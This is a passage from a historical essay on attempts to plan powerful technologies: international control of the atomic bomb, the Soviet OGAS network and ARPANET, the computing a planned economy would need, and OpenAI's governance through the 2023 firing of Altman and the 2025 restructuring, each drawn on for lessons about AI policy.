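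Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, so he changed it. His version left most mining to private companies and promised swift punishment for violators. He also wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters, so that none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could shield itself or an ally from punishment.

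Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946 and told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", where "quick" means living. Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls the plan revolutionary. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
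| **American bombs** | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
| **Punishment** | Swift, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| **Veto on atomic matters** | Abolished | Kept |

### Why they could not agree

Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. If Baruch's plan had broken down after its first step, the Americans would have learned where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and how far its scientists had got, and would still have had all their bombs. If Gromyko's plan had broken down after three months, the Americans would have had no bombs and little idea of what the Soviet Union was building in secret.

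Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared Baruch's plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

Splitting the process into smaller steps might have helped, but Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it would not have solved the problem of inspections. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspections that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state. Proposals to verify an AI agreement by monitoring computer chips have a similar problem.

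The quarrel over the veto was less important than it looked. As Wallace and others pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the rest could respond however they liked, including by going to war, and no Security Council vote would stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was crucial, which left him little room to compromise.

Meanwhile, the United States kept making bombs. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party newspaper, asked why Baruch's plan allowed this to continue through most of the process. The monopoly also made the Americans less willing to compromise, because Baruch and his advisers thought their country would dominate atomic weapons for decades even if the talks failed.

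In December 1946, ten countries on the Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, so the Soviet abstention was in effect a veto.

*The Baruch Plan*, a study for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later called the proposal an "early, serious attempt" at international control. Oppenheimer's group was certainly serious, but it is harder to say this of the American and Soviet governments. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, as well as information about the American programme. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and most historians doubt he would have accepted any form of control.

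### Groves's forecast and the Soviet bomb

Groves believed that the American monopoly would last for many years, for two reasons. First, the United States and Britain had been buying up the world's uranium. In December 1945, he claimed that they controlled 97% of its output, and he thought that using the poorer Soviet ore would take a revolution in technology. Second, he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. In a 1948 magazine article, he called its contrast with American industry "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

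The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Ord reports that spying probably saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Among the most valuable spies was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Without the spies, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before 1956, when one American war plan assumed the US monopoly would end. Low-grade uranium ore was too common for anyone to control for long.

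Better forecasts were available. In September 1944, Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But Groves decided who could see secret information, and he could win an argument by saying that his opponents didn't know the facts. Zaidi and Dafoe say that secrecy rules stifled Bush, Conant and Szilard when they disagreed with Groves about Soviet uranium. The public, which knew even less, instead overestimated Soviet progress. In October 1947, about 60% of Americans thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

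Because of secrecy, even the people making policy on the bomb did not know how many the United States had. In January 1946, military planners wanted 98 bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities and another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year, the United States had about seven. When Lilienthal told Truman in 1947 how few there were, the president was visibly shocked.

The small number of bombs also helps explain why the United States did not use its monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb by force. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening one. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and nobody knew where all the Soviet atomic plants were. A war would probably have let the Red Army occupy much of Europe, and the American public did not want another war so soon after the last. A group that gets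 a decisive technology first may still be unable to exploit it before its rivals catch up. But an AI company could copy its best system much faster than Groves could make bombs, so its lead might be easier to use.

### Ten thousand bombs

The United States had more than 100 bombs in 1949. By 1959, there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, many of them hydrogen bombs, far more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. This hundredfold increase means the total doubled about every 18 months.

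Nobody had proposed a stockpile this large at the start. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a weapon to deter Hitler. The planners of 1946 wanted only 196 bombs, even though they were preparing to destroy the main Soviet cities and did not know how few bombs they had. Officials approved each increase, often for reasons that made sense to them, such as a new Soviet weapon or competition with another branch of their own armed forces. Mills would have attributed the final total to drift, although a small and identifiable group made most of the decisions.

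### Could control have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that policymaking looked more like Lindblom's "muddling through" than grand strategy. Officials lacked information and fought over who was in charge. Many supported international control for reasons that had little to do with the bomb. Byrnes, for instance, set up the Acheson-Lilienthal committee partly to stop Congress from taking over atomic diplomacy. Such support was useful, but it disappeared when circumstances changed.

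They do not think a better process would have saved the plan, because so many things were working against an agreement that removing one or two of them would have made no difference. An agreement might have required something as drastic as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, or a much smaller conflict of interest in Europe. They are more impressed that the country with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history seriously discussed giving it up, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier.

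Ord's emphasis on individuals mostly concerns how the bomb came to exist, so it conflicts less with this conclusion than it seems to. One stubborn visitor could speed up the Manhattan Project because the American government already had the money and the scientists. A treaty required two hostile governments to change what they wanted. The treaty effort also came late. If Bohr's proposal had a chance, it was probably before Hiroshima showed Stalin what the bomb could do. Ord thinks the United States would have lost little by trying Bohr's proposal, since Soviet spies already had access to the secrets he wanted to share.

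Ord's lesson for AI is that a lead is hard to keep. He would expect important ideas to leak within about two months to two years, even with security as good as that at Los Alamos. A company that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards might therefore have almost no time for the safety work. He also thinks that the atomic scientists foresaw the main problems and tried hard to prevent them, but that their efforts did not obviously do good overall. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks AI policy mainly lacks foresight.

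### Did planning succeed later?

One objection is that the story shouldn't end in 1946. The Soviet Union and the United States never fought a nuclear war, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much of what Baruch had failed to do. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

The treaty is the stronger part of this objection, because far fewer countries have built the bomb than people expected. It also used more modest methods than Baruch's. After the talks failed, governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, which inspected civilian plants but did not own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that such partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a powerful monopoly. But the treaty dealt with the spread of nuclear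 weapons to new countries and set no limit on existing arsenals. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s.

The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited those arsenals but did little to reduce them. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that they prepared the way for treaties that did. ControlAI campaigns for international limits on AI, so it has a reason to view the agreements favorably, but large reductions did follow.

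Deterrence is weaker evidence of planning. Strategists worked out much of the theory after both sides had the weapons, and it's hard to tell whether the system or luck prevented nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1949, the chance of avoiding one until 2026 would have been about 46%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 10%. Survival is therefore some evidence against a very high risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk was 1% a year or almost nothing. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The outcome depended on the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who correctly decided that it was a false alarm, and no strategist had planned for that.

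Late planning was possible because the world survived the 23 years between Hiroshima and the treaty. It also helped that once a country can destroy its enemy even after being attacked, it gains little from more bombs and can accept a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the gains from better AI would shrink in this way. If each improvement keeps giving its owner an advantage, Washington and Beijing will find it harder to agree in any talks on where to stop.

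## Computer networks in the Soviet Union and the United States

The Manhattan Project set out to make one product, whereas Soviet scientists in the 1960s wanted to plan the production of millions by linking the country's factories and ministries through a national computer network. The Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, turned them down in 1970. By then the United States had started ARPANET, a small experimental network that was not meant to plan an economy and that grew into the internet.

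### Can anyone plan a whole economy?

If the Soviet network had worked, it would have settled an argument economists had been having since 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not make rational economic decisions. Suppose an official can build a bridge from steel or concrete. In a market economy he can compare their prices, which reflect what other people would pay to use the same materials. If the state owns all the steel and concrete, nobody buys or sells them, so he has no such prices and can't tell which bridge would waste less.

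The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that officials could find the right prices by trial and error, much as he thought markets did. A planning board would announce a price for every material and tell the managers of state factories to treat it as fixed. The board would then raise the price if there was a shortage and lower it if unsold stock piled up.

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, thought this missed the main difficulty. In 1945 he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipping agent knows which boat is about to leave half empty and can act on it, but he could hardly put everything he knows of this kind in a report to the capital. Prices let people respond to facts they have never heard of. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers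 use less of it without needing to know why.

Shortly before he died in 1965, Lange returned to the subject. He said he could put his equations into an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. This is a better answer to Mises than to Hayek, because someone still has to give the computer local knowledge, such as which boats are half-empty.

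### Glushkov's proposal

Anatolii Kitov, a Soviet engineer and colonel, seems to have been the first person anywhere to propose a national civilian computer network, according to *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (Peters, 2009). His proposal failed, but Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, spent twenty years promoting a larger one. Glushkov wanted to apply cybernetics, the study of control in machines, living things and organisations, to the whole Soviet economy.

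Victor Glushkov called his proposal the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he dictated in hospital in January 1982, he says he designed the network between 1962 and 1964 at the personal request of Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964. He sent the design to the government, which made no decision.

*Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, an admiring account by Glushkov's former colleague Malinovsky, gives the most detailed figures. OGAS would have had about 200 regional computer centres and 10,000 local ones, with computers at the workplaces of scientists, engineers and administrators. The state would still have made decisions by plan, but with up-to-date figures from factories and with computer models to predict imbalances. Glushkov may also have wanted electronic money.

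Glushkov expected OGAS to take 15 to 20 years and cost about 20 billion roubles, and told Kosygin it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined. But he also calculated that it would start to pay for itself within five years and eventually at least double the size of the economy. He wanted a powerful state committee to run it, like the ones in charge of rockets and bombs.

Glushkov's plan was coherent in most respects, with a goal, a budget, a timetable and an organisation to carry it out. He also had a rule that researchers should take on a long project only if every stage would be useful by itself, and the first computer centres would have had some value even if nobody had built the rest. But only the Politburo could give him the resources to build the network.

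### The Politburo's decision

Kosygin and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the arms industry, supported the idea, but others did not. According to Malinovsky, Andrei Kirilenko, a secretary of the party's Central Committee, told Glushkov that he could raise a factory's output by 5% just by making a speech to the workers, much better than Glushkov's 2%.

The Politburo discussed OGAS on 1 October 1970. According to the New East Digital Archive, Kosygin and Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, had promised Glushkov their support. But neither attended. Kosygin was in Cairo for the funeral of Gamal Abdel Nasser, the president of Egypt, who had died three days earlier. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against the plan. His ministry was a rival of the Central Statistical Administration, and whichever controlled the network would have gained power over the other.

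The Politburo refused to create the committee. The party congress of 1971 endorsed more computer systems for individual factories and offices, but no national network to connect them. When Glushkov got back to Kyiv, the head of the Ukrainian party told him to stop promoting OGAS to senior officials and work on systems for factories.

Nasser's heart attack may have decided the outcome of the October 1970 meeting, but it probably mattered much less to whether the Soviet Union would have a working OGAS by 1990. The government had already failed to act on the design for six years. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces how officials circulated, debated and revised several such proposals in the 1960s and 1970s. A favourable vote would have begun at least 15 years of work that depended on the same ministries.

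### Why did OGAS fail?

Benjamin Peters, a media historian, blames the institutions. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) argues that ARPANET benefited from well-managed state subsidies and researchers who worked together, while Soviet ministries and institutes competed without any rules. In his words, "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". He added in an interview with CaMP Anthropology that the economic ministries could resist reform because they were free to pursue their own interest in keeping things as they were.

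Glushkov's memoir contains a small test of this explanation. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, his institute developed a standard management system for a radio factory at Kuntsevo, near Moscow. He obtained orders that 600 systems under construction in nine ministries must follow the same design. Only the Ministry of Machine Building did so on a large scale, installing at least 50 systems. It had started later than the others and had little of its own to give up. Ministries that had already designed their own systems put the Kuntsevo name on them and carried on as before. The ministries had the same technology and were all under orders from above, so neither bad computers nor a refusal by the Politburo can explain the difference.

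A technical explanation still has some merit. Soviet computers were falling behind, and in the early 1970s the industry lacked storage devices and common standards for equipment. The government had decided to copy the IBM 360, an American range of computers, and this work took up much of the industry's effort. Even Malinovsky, who thinks OGAS would have been a great success, concedes that people could call it premature because the computers of the time were not very sophisticated.

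But the Soviet Union did build networks when one organisation was in charge. The armed forces had them for missile defence in the 1950s, and the Academy of Sciences connected its institutes from 1978. Some of the technical weakness also had institutional causes, since computers lacked common standards because ministries developed them separately. Officials could also be timid about new ideas. Glushkov recalls that the State Planning Committee rejected one of his proposals because the Americans had nothing like it. He says the planners hurried to catch up with Sweden after he persuaded a Swedish firm to use the concept in its publicity and sent them the brochures.

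The financial explanation is weaker than it looks. Spread over 15 to 20 years, the 20 billion roubles for OGAS comes to between 1 and 1.3 billion a year, and the government had found the money for rockets and nuclear weapons. Sceptics had good reason to distrust Glushkov's promise that OGAS would double the economy. But Malinovsky says the same leadership also held back cheaper factory systems, which opponents called unreliable and unprofitable.

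Peters therefore seems to be largely right about why nobody built OGAS, but this doesn't show that it would have worked. A hostile review in Furtherfield complains that he gives too little technical detail to tell whether any of the Soviet proposals would have produced something like the internet. Local users did benefit from computer models without a national network, according to *How Not to Network a Nation* in Times Higher Education.

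Malinovsky also suspects that party leaders did not want the economy under scientific control because it would have reduced their own power. If he is right, OGAS fits poorly with the fear of a planning elite, because a small group with enormous power was offered a detailed plan and preferred a disorganised system in which its members could still do favours and give speeches. The heads of AI companies and governments may likewise be reluctant to adopt any plan that tells them what to do. The Soviet leadership could send tanks into Prague in 1968 but could not get its own ministries to use the same software, which is a reason not to treat such a group as one person.

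### A smaller attempt in Chile

Chile tried something similar on a much smaller budget. In 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a system for running the industries it was nationalising. Beer's project, Cybersyn, collected production figures from factories by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages. A computer in Santiago checked the figures for unusual changes. If it found one, the factory had some time to solve the problem before the system alerted anyone higher up. Beer hoped this would let factories run themselves most of the time.

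Cybersyn was most useful in an emergency its designers had not expected. In October 1972, truck owners went on strike to bring down the government. Officials used the telex machines, the simplest part of the system, to find out which roads were open and where supplies were short, and directed the few trucks still running. This helped the government survive without any mathematical model of the economy. In September 1973, the armed forces overthrew Allende and abandoned the project, so nobody knows whether the rest of the system would have worked.

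### What ARPANET's sponsors planned

ARPANET was also a government project. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Department of Defense, paid for it and chose the universities and companies that built it. Its managers wanted researchers to be able to use each other's computers, which were expensive and often incompatible. Bob Taylor, who started the project, had three terminals in his office, each connected to a different computer, and thought one terminal should be enough to reach all three.

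Taylor and his colleagues said they designed ARPANET to share computers. *The Soviet InterNyet*, published by the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, repeats a popular story that they wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack. That was the aim of separate research at the RAND Corporation, whose ideas resembled ARPANET's.

The first two computers, at the University of California in Los Angeles and at Stanford, connected on 29 October 1969, according to Gizmodo. Two years later, Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at one of the contractors, wrote a program for sending messages between machines, though nobody had asked him to. Email soon became the network's main use. The agency then paid for a common set of rules that let separate networks exchange data. These rules became the basis of the internet, though nobody had planned for online shops or social media. In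 the 1980s, the National Science Foundation built a faster network for universities and at first banned most commercial traffic from it.

ARPANET's sponsors had a clear goal and enough money, and they achieved what they set out to do, so it would be misleading to cite the network as a success without planning. They couldn't foresee what people would mostly use it for, but they didn't need to, because the design let users add new programs without asking permission. ARPANET was already useful when it connected a handful of universities, whereas OGAS needed thousands of offices to agree on what to report and to whom before it could do its main job.

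A public network would probably have appeared anyway once computers became cheap. France, for instance, built a national system called Minitel. But an internet that grew out of a telephone monopoly might have been much less open to inventions like Tomlinson's. This is a reason to expect surprises even from a well-managed AI project, and some could be dangerous.

### How much computing would a planned economy need?

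*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) examines whether a computer could have worked out the best economic plan if every Soviet ministry had cooperated, using mathematics that Soviet planners helped to invent. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, was writing about *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the dream of a planned economy.

The method is linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. A planner chooses how much of each good to make so as to get the highest total value from limited supplies of labour, machines and materials. The method assumes that the ten-thousandth towel takes as many resources to make as the first.

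Let n be the number of quantities to choose, m the number of limits that the plan must respect, and ε the error that the planner will accept. The best methods Shalizi knew of needed a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n^2 × log(1/ε).

If the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of quantities, n, the work grows as n^3.5. A problem with 1,000 times as many quantities then takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long. Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps, because the work depends on the error only through its logarithm.

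The Soviet economy had about 12 million different products in 1983. In 2012, a good program on a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan that accounts for transport has to count the same coat in two places as two goods. The table applies his rule to different numbers of places.

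| Places | Quantities to choose | Time for one plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 1 second |
| 10 | 120 million | 53 minutes |
| 100 | 1.2 billion | 116 days |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 1,000 years |
| 1 million | 12 trillion | 30 trillion years |

Shalizi considers 1,000 places a very conservative figure for a country the size of the Soviet Union. Planners would also have to separate goods by date if the goods spoil or people need them at a particular time.

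Lange's idea of setting only the prices doesn't avoid the problem, because as far as anyone knew, finding the best prices took as much computing as finding the best plan. A market avoids it because it doesn't have to find the best answer. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that people who trade in pairs can approach a stable set of prices in a time that grows only as the square of the number of goods. With 1,000 times as many goods, that takes a million times as long instead of 30 billion times. But the result depends on who trades with whom first.

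### What faster machines change

Faster computers help less than one might expect because the work grows so quickly. A machine twice as fast can handle only about 22% more quantities in the same time, and one 1,000 times as fast can handle about seven times as many. Computing the 1,000-place plan in a second would require about 35 doublings of computing speed, which Shalizi thought might take half a century. The million-place plan would require about 70 doublings.

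But a government might be content with one plan a year. For 1,000 places, that would require a machine only 1,000 times as fast as the imaginary one in Shalizi's estimate. This may already be possible, because a large AI data centre now has hundreds of thousands of chips, each much faster than a desktop computer of 2012, although it is hard to divide such a calculation among many chips. Since he wrote, theorists have also found methods with better guarantees on running time. If the work grew as n^2.5, the 1,000-place plan would take one year even on his original machine. His rule also gives the time for the hardest problems of a given size, and a real economy might be easier. He doubts it would be much easier, because every industry competes for the same workers.

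The thousand-year figure is therefore not a good reason to think central planning will always be impossible. Fixed costs are a more lasting difficulty. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much half empty as full, and a steel mill is useless until it is complete. Linear programming can't represent this, and no general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. Planners could still look for a good plan instead of the best one, as companies do.

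### Honest figures and agreed aims

A perfect computer would also need true information. Soviet factory managers had good reason to understate what they could produce, to get easier targets, and to ask for more materials than they needed. Shalizi points out that statistical methods can cope with random errors, but that there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie. More computing power could even make planning worse if it gave planners more confidence in false figures. OGAS might have exposed some lies by comparing reports from different factories, which would have given managers another reason to oppose it.

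Even with honest reports, the planners would have to tell the computer what to aim for. If making more towels means making fewer nappies, someone must decide how many nappies a towel is worth. Kantorovich avoided this problem by assuming that planners had already fixed the proportions, such as three nappies for every towel, and wanted as many sets as possible. But someone would still have to choose the proportions for 12 million products in thousands of places.

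Companies can avoid most of this problem by aiming for profit. They plan a great deal internally, and Shalizi thinks such planning will spread as computers improve. He doesn't think markets give society good aims, since a rich person's whim counts for more in them than a poor person's hunger. But producers can learn from markets what people will buy, and he knows of no other feedback that works as well. An elected parliament could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in millions of details, and each detail would involve choosing whose wants matter more.

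Shalizi argues that a dictator could not settle the matter just by giving orders, because one person has no real opinion about most of the goods in an economy. The dictator would have to leave nearly all the choices to officials, as an elected government would. A ruler with advanced AI could leave them to the AI instead, which might be faster and more consistent, but he would still decide very little of the plan himself.

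## OpenAI's plan to keep AGI out of one person's hands

The founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, expected somebody to build AGI before long, and they wanted to make sure that nobody, including any of them, would control it alone. They never tried to plan anything as large as an economy. Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued the others, and many of their early emails came out in court. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines these with emails that OpenAI published to defend itself. Each side had reasons to release what it did, but the emails are better evidence than memoirs because the founders wrote them before they knew how things would turn out.

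### Five people in charge

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk agreed to the whole proposal, under which the five would use the technology for the good of the world and decide how to do so when it wasn't obvious.

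This was still rule by a small group, though its members could outvote each other. Altman also thought whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't be on the board. In November he promised a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders who could demand that it release something dangerous because it would make money. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and as widely distributed as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy that the Future of Life Institute published the same day, has the word "safely" at the end of that sentence, but the version on OpenAI's website does not.

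In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, although many people assumed it meant OpenAI would publish its research. He also said it was fine not to share the science, though sharing it helped with recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied, "Yup."

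The rival they feared most was DeepMind, a London laboratory run by Demis Hassabis and owned by Google since 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a competitor, and Hassabis and his colleagues were themselves trying to reduce Google's control over their laboratory.

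### The founders' fear of each other

By 2017 OpenAI's researchers had realised they needed far more computing power. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he thought AGI might eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware. Greg Brockman, another founder, sketched a three-stage path in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, start a for-profit company in 2018, and later become a government project. He wrote "when: ??" next to the last stage.

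A for-profit company would have owners, so the founders had to settle who would control it. Brockman and Sutskever discussed the terms with Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between them and Musk. She reported that the two men's one firm demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board that would grow to about 16 people, with four appointed by him.

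On 20 September 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that OpenAI existed partly "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis would create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, so they thought it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them he didn't want to control AGI. But he had also told them he hated being a chief executive, and then insisted on the job so that everyone would know who was in charge.

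Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so badly, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had avoided the question of control because they were thinking about how much money they might make. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

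Musk offered to give up most of his control as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman worried that he would change his mind once the company was close to AGI, when nobody could hold him to the offer. Any rule meant to limit a group's power has this weakness if the group can rewrite the rule.

The founders kept the nonprofit, but they still needed money. In January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He thought its only hope was to join his car company, Tesla, and use its revenue. The others refused, and he left the board in February.

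### What the safeguards were for

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Many plans for AI lack this kind of provision for failure. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival had good values and how close it was to AGI, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to conclude that its rivals are careless or not as far ahead as they claim.

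In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A $10 million investment that grew to $3 billion, for example, would pay the investor $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which its founders expected to happen if it built AGI. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later explained that without a cap it might be tempted to pursue ever more profit and release something catastrophically dangerous.

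The nonprofit's board controlled the new company and could fire its chief executive, who by then was Altman. According to OpenAI (2019), only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company. Those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The other safeguards depended on this board, because someone had to decide when to help a rival or hold back a product. In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that the board's power to fire him was important.

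### Five days in November 2023

Five months later, the board fired Altman. Four of its six members wanted him gone: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and two directors with ties to AI safety, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Four votes would not have been enough earlier that year, when the board had nine members, but three had since left and the rest could not agree on replacements.

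The directors dismissed Altman on a video call around midday on Friday 17 November. They publicly accused him of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned that evening. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, but learned of the decision only just before the public did.

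On Saturday a senior manager told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with wrongdoing or the company's safety practices. This made the board's statement even harder to understand. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors began talking to him.

Altman came to the office on Sunday with a visitor's badge to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Shortly before midnight in San Francisco, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

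On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. News also came out that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, but these talks looked more like an attempt to rescue the company than an application of the Charter.

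The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman had his job back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman had to accept an investigation and did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

### What the directors had prepared

The directors had prepared the case against Altman in some detail. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from Murati. The directors had also arranged for Murati to take over, but she soon tried to bring Altman back.

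The old board had not prepared for resistance. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the investigation found that the old board had acted within its powers but in a hurry, without a full inquiry or any warning to important partners, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. But many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk.

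Toner said in a 2024 podcast that the directors had kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. That may well be true, but secrecy also prevented them from winning over employees or Microsoft in advance. They could at least have prepared a public explanation to release after the call, when they had nothing left to hide from Altman.

The employees' letter worked much like the coups Singh studied. Someone thinking of leaving OpenAI would want to know how many colleagues would do the same, and could see that from the growing list of names. Microsoft's offer removed most of the financial risk of leaving.

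It also took away the board's last threat. No one could force the directors to resign, and they could have kept control of OpenAI while nearly everyone left. But those employees would then have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit to supervise them. The board legally controlled the company, but the company's main assets were employees who could leave. If AI systems had been doing most of the research, as the coup report predicts they will, the employees' threat to leave would have been much weaker, and the directors might have won.

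### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would receive a large block of shares, and the business would operate as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. OpenAI needed a great deal of money, and investors had made some of their funding conditional on a new structure.

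The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, can intervene to protect a charity's assets. After talks with them, OpenAI gave up part of the plan in May 2025. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would continue to control it. Fortune (2025) quotes a letter in which Altman gives the talks as one reason for the change.

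OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and rights to more shares later, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

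OpenAI also abolished the profit cap. In the earlier example, the investor would now keep the whole $3 billion. The Foundation now owns a share of all the value instead of everything above a limit. It therefore gets more if OpenAI is merely very successful, but less if AGI produces most of the world's wealth, which is the case the founders designed the cap for.

The wording of OpenAI's aims changed too. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, which, as Euronews (2026) pointed out, no longer included the promise to step aside for a safer rival. Altman still warned about concentrated power. On his blog he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the only solution was for nobody to have the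 ring.

### Musk's day in court

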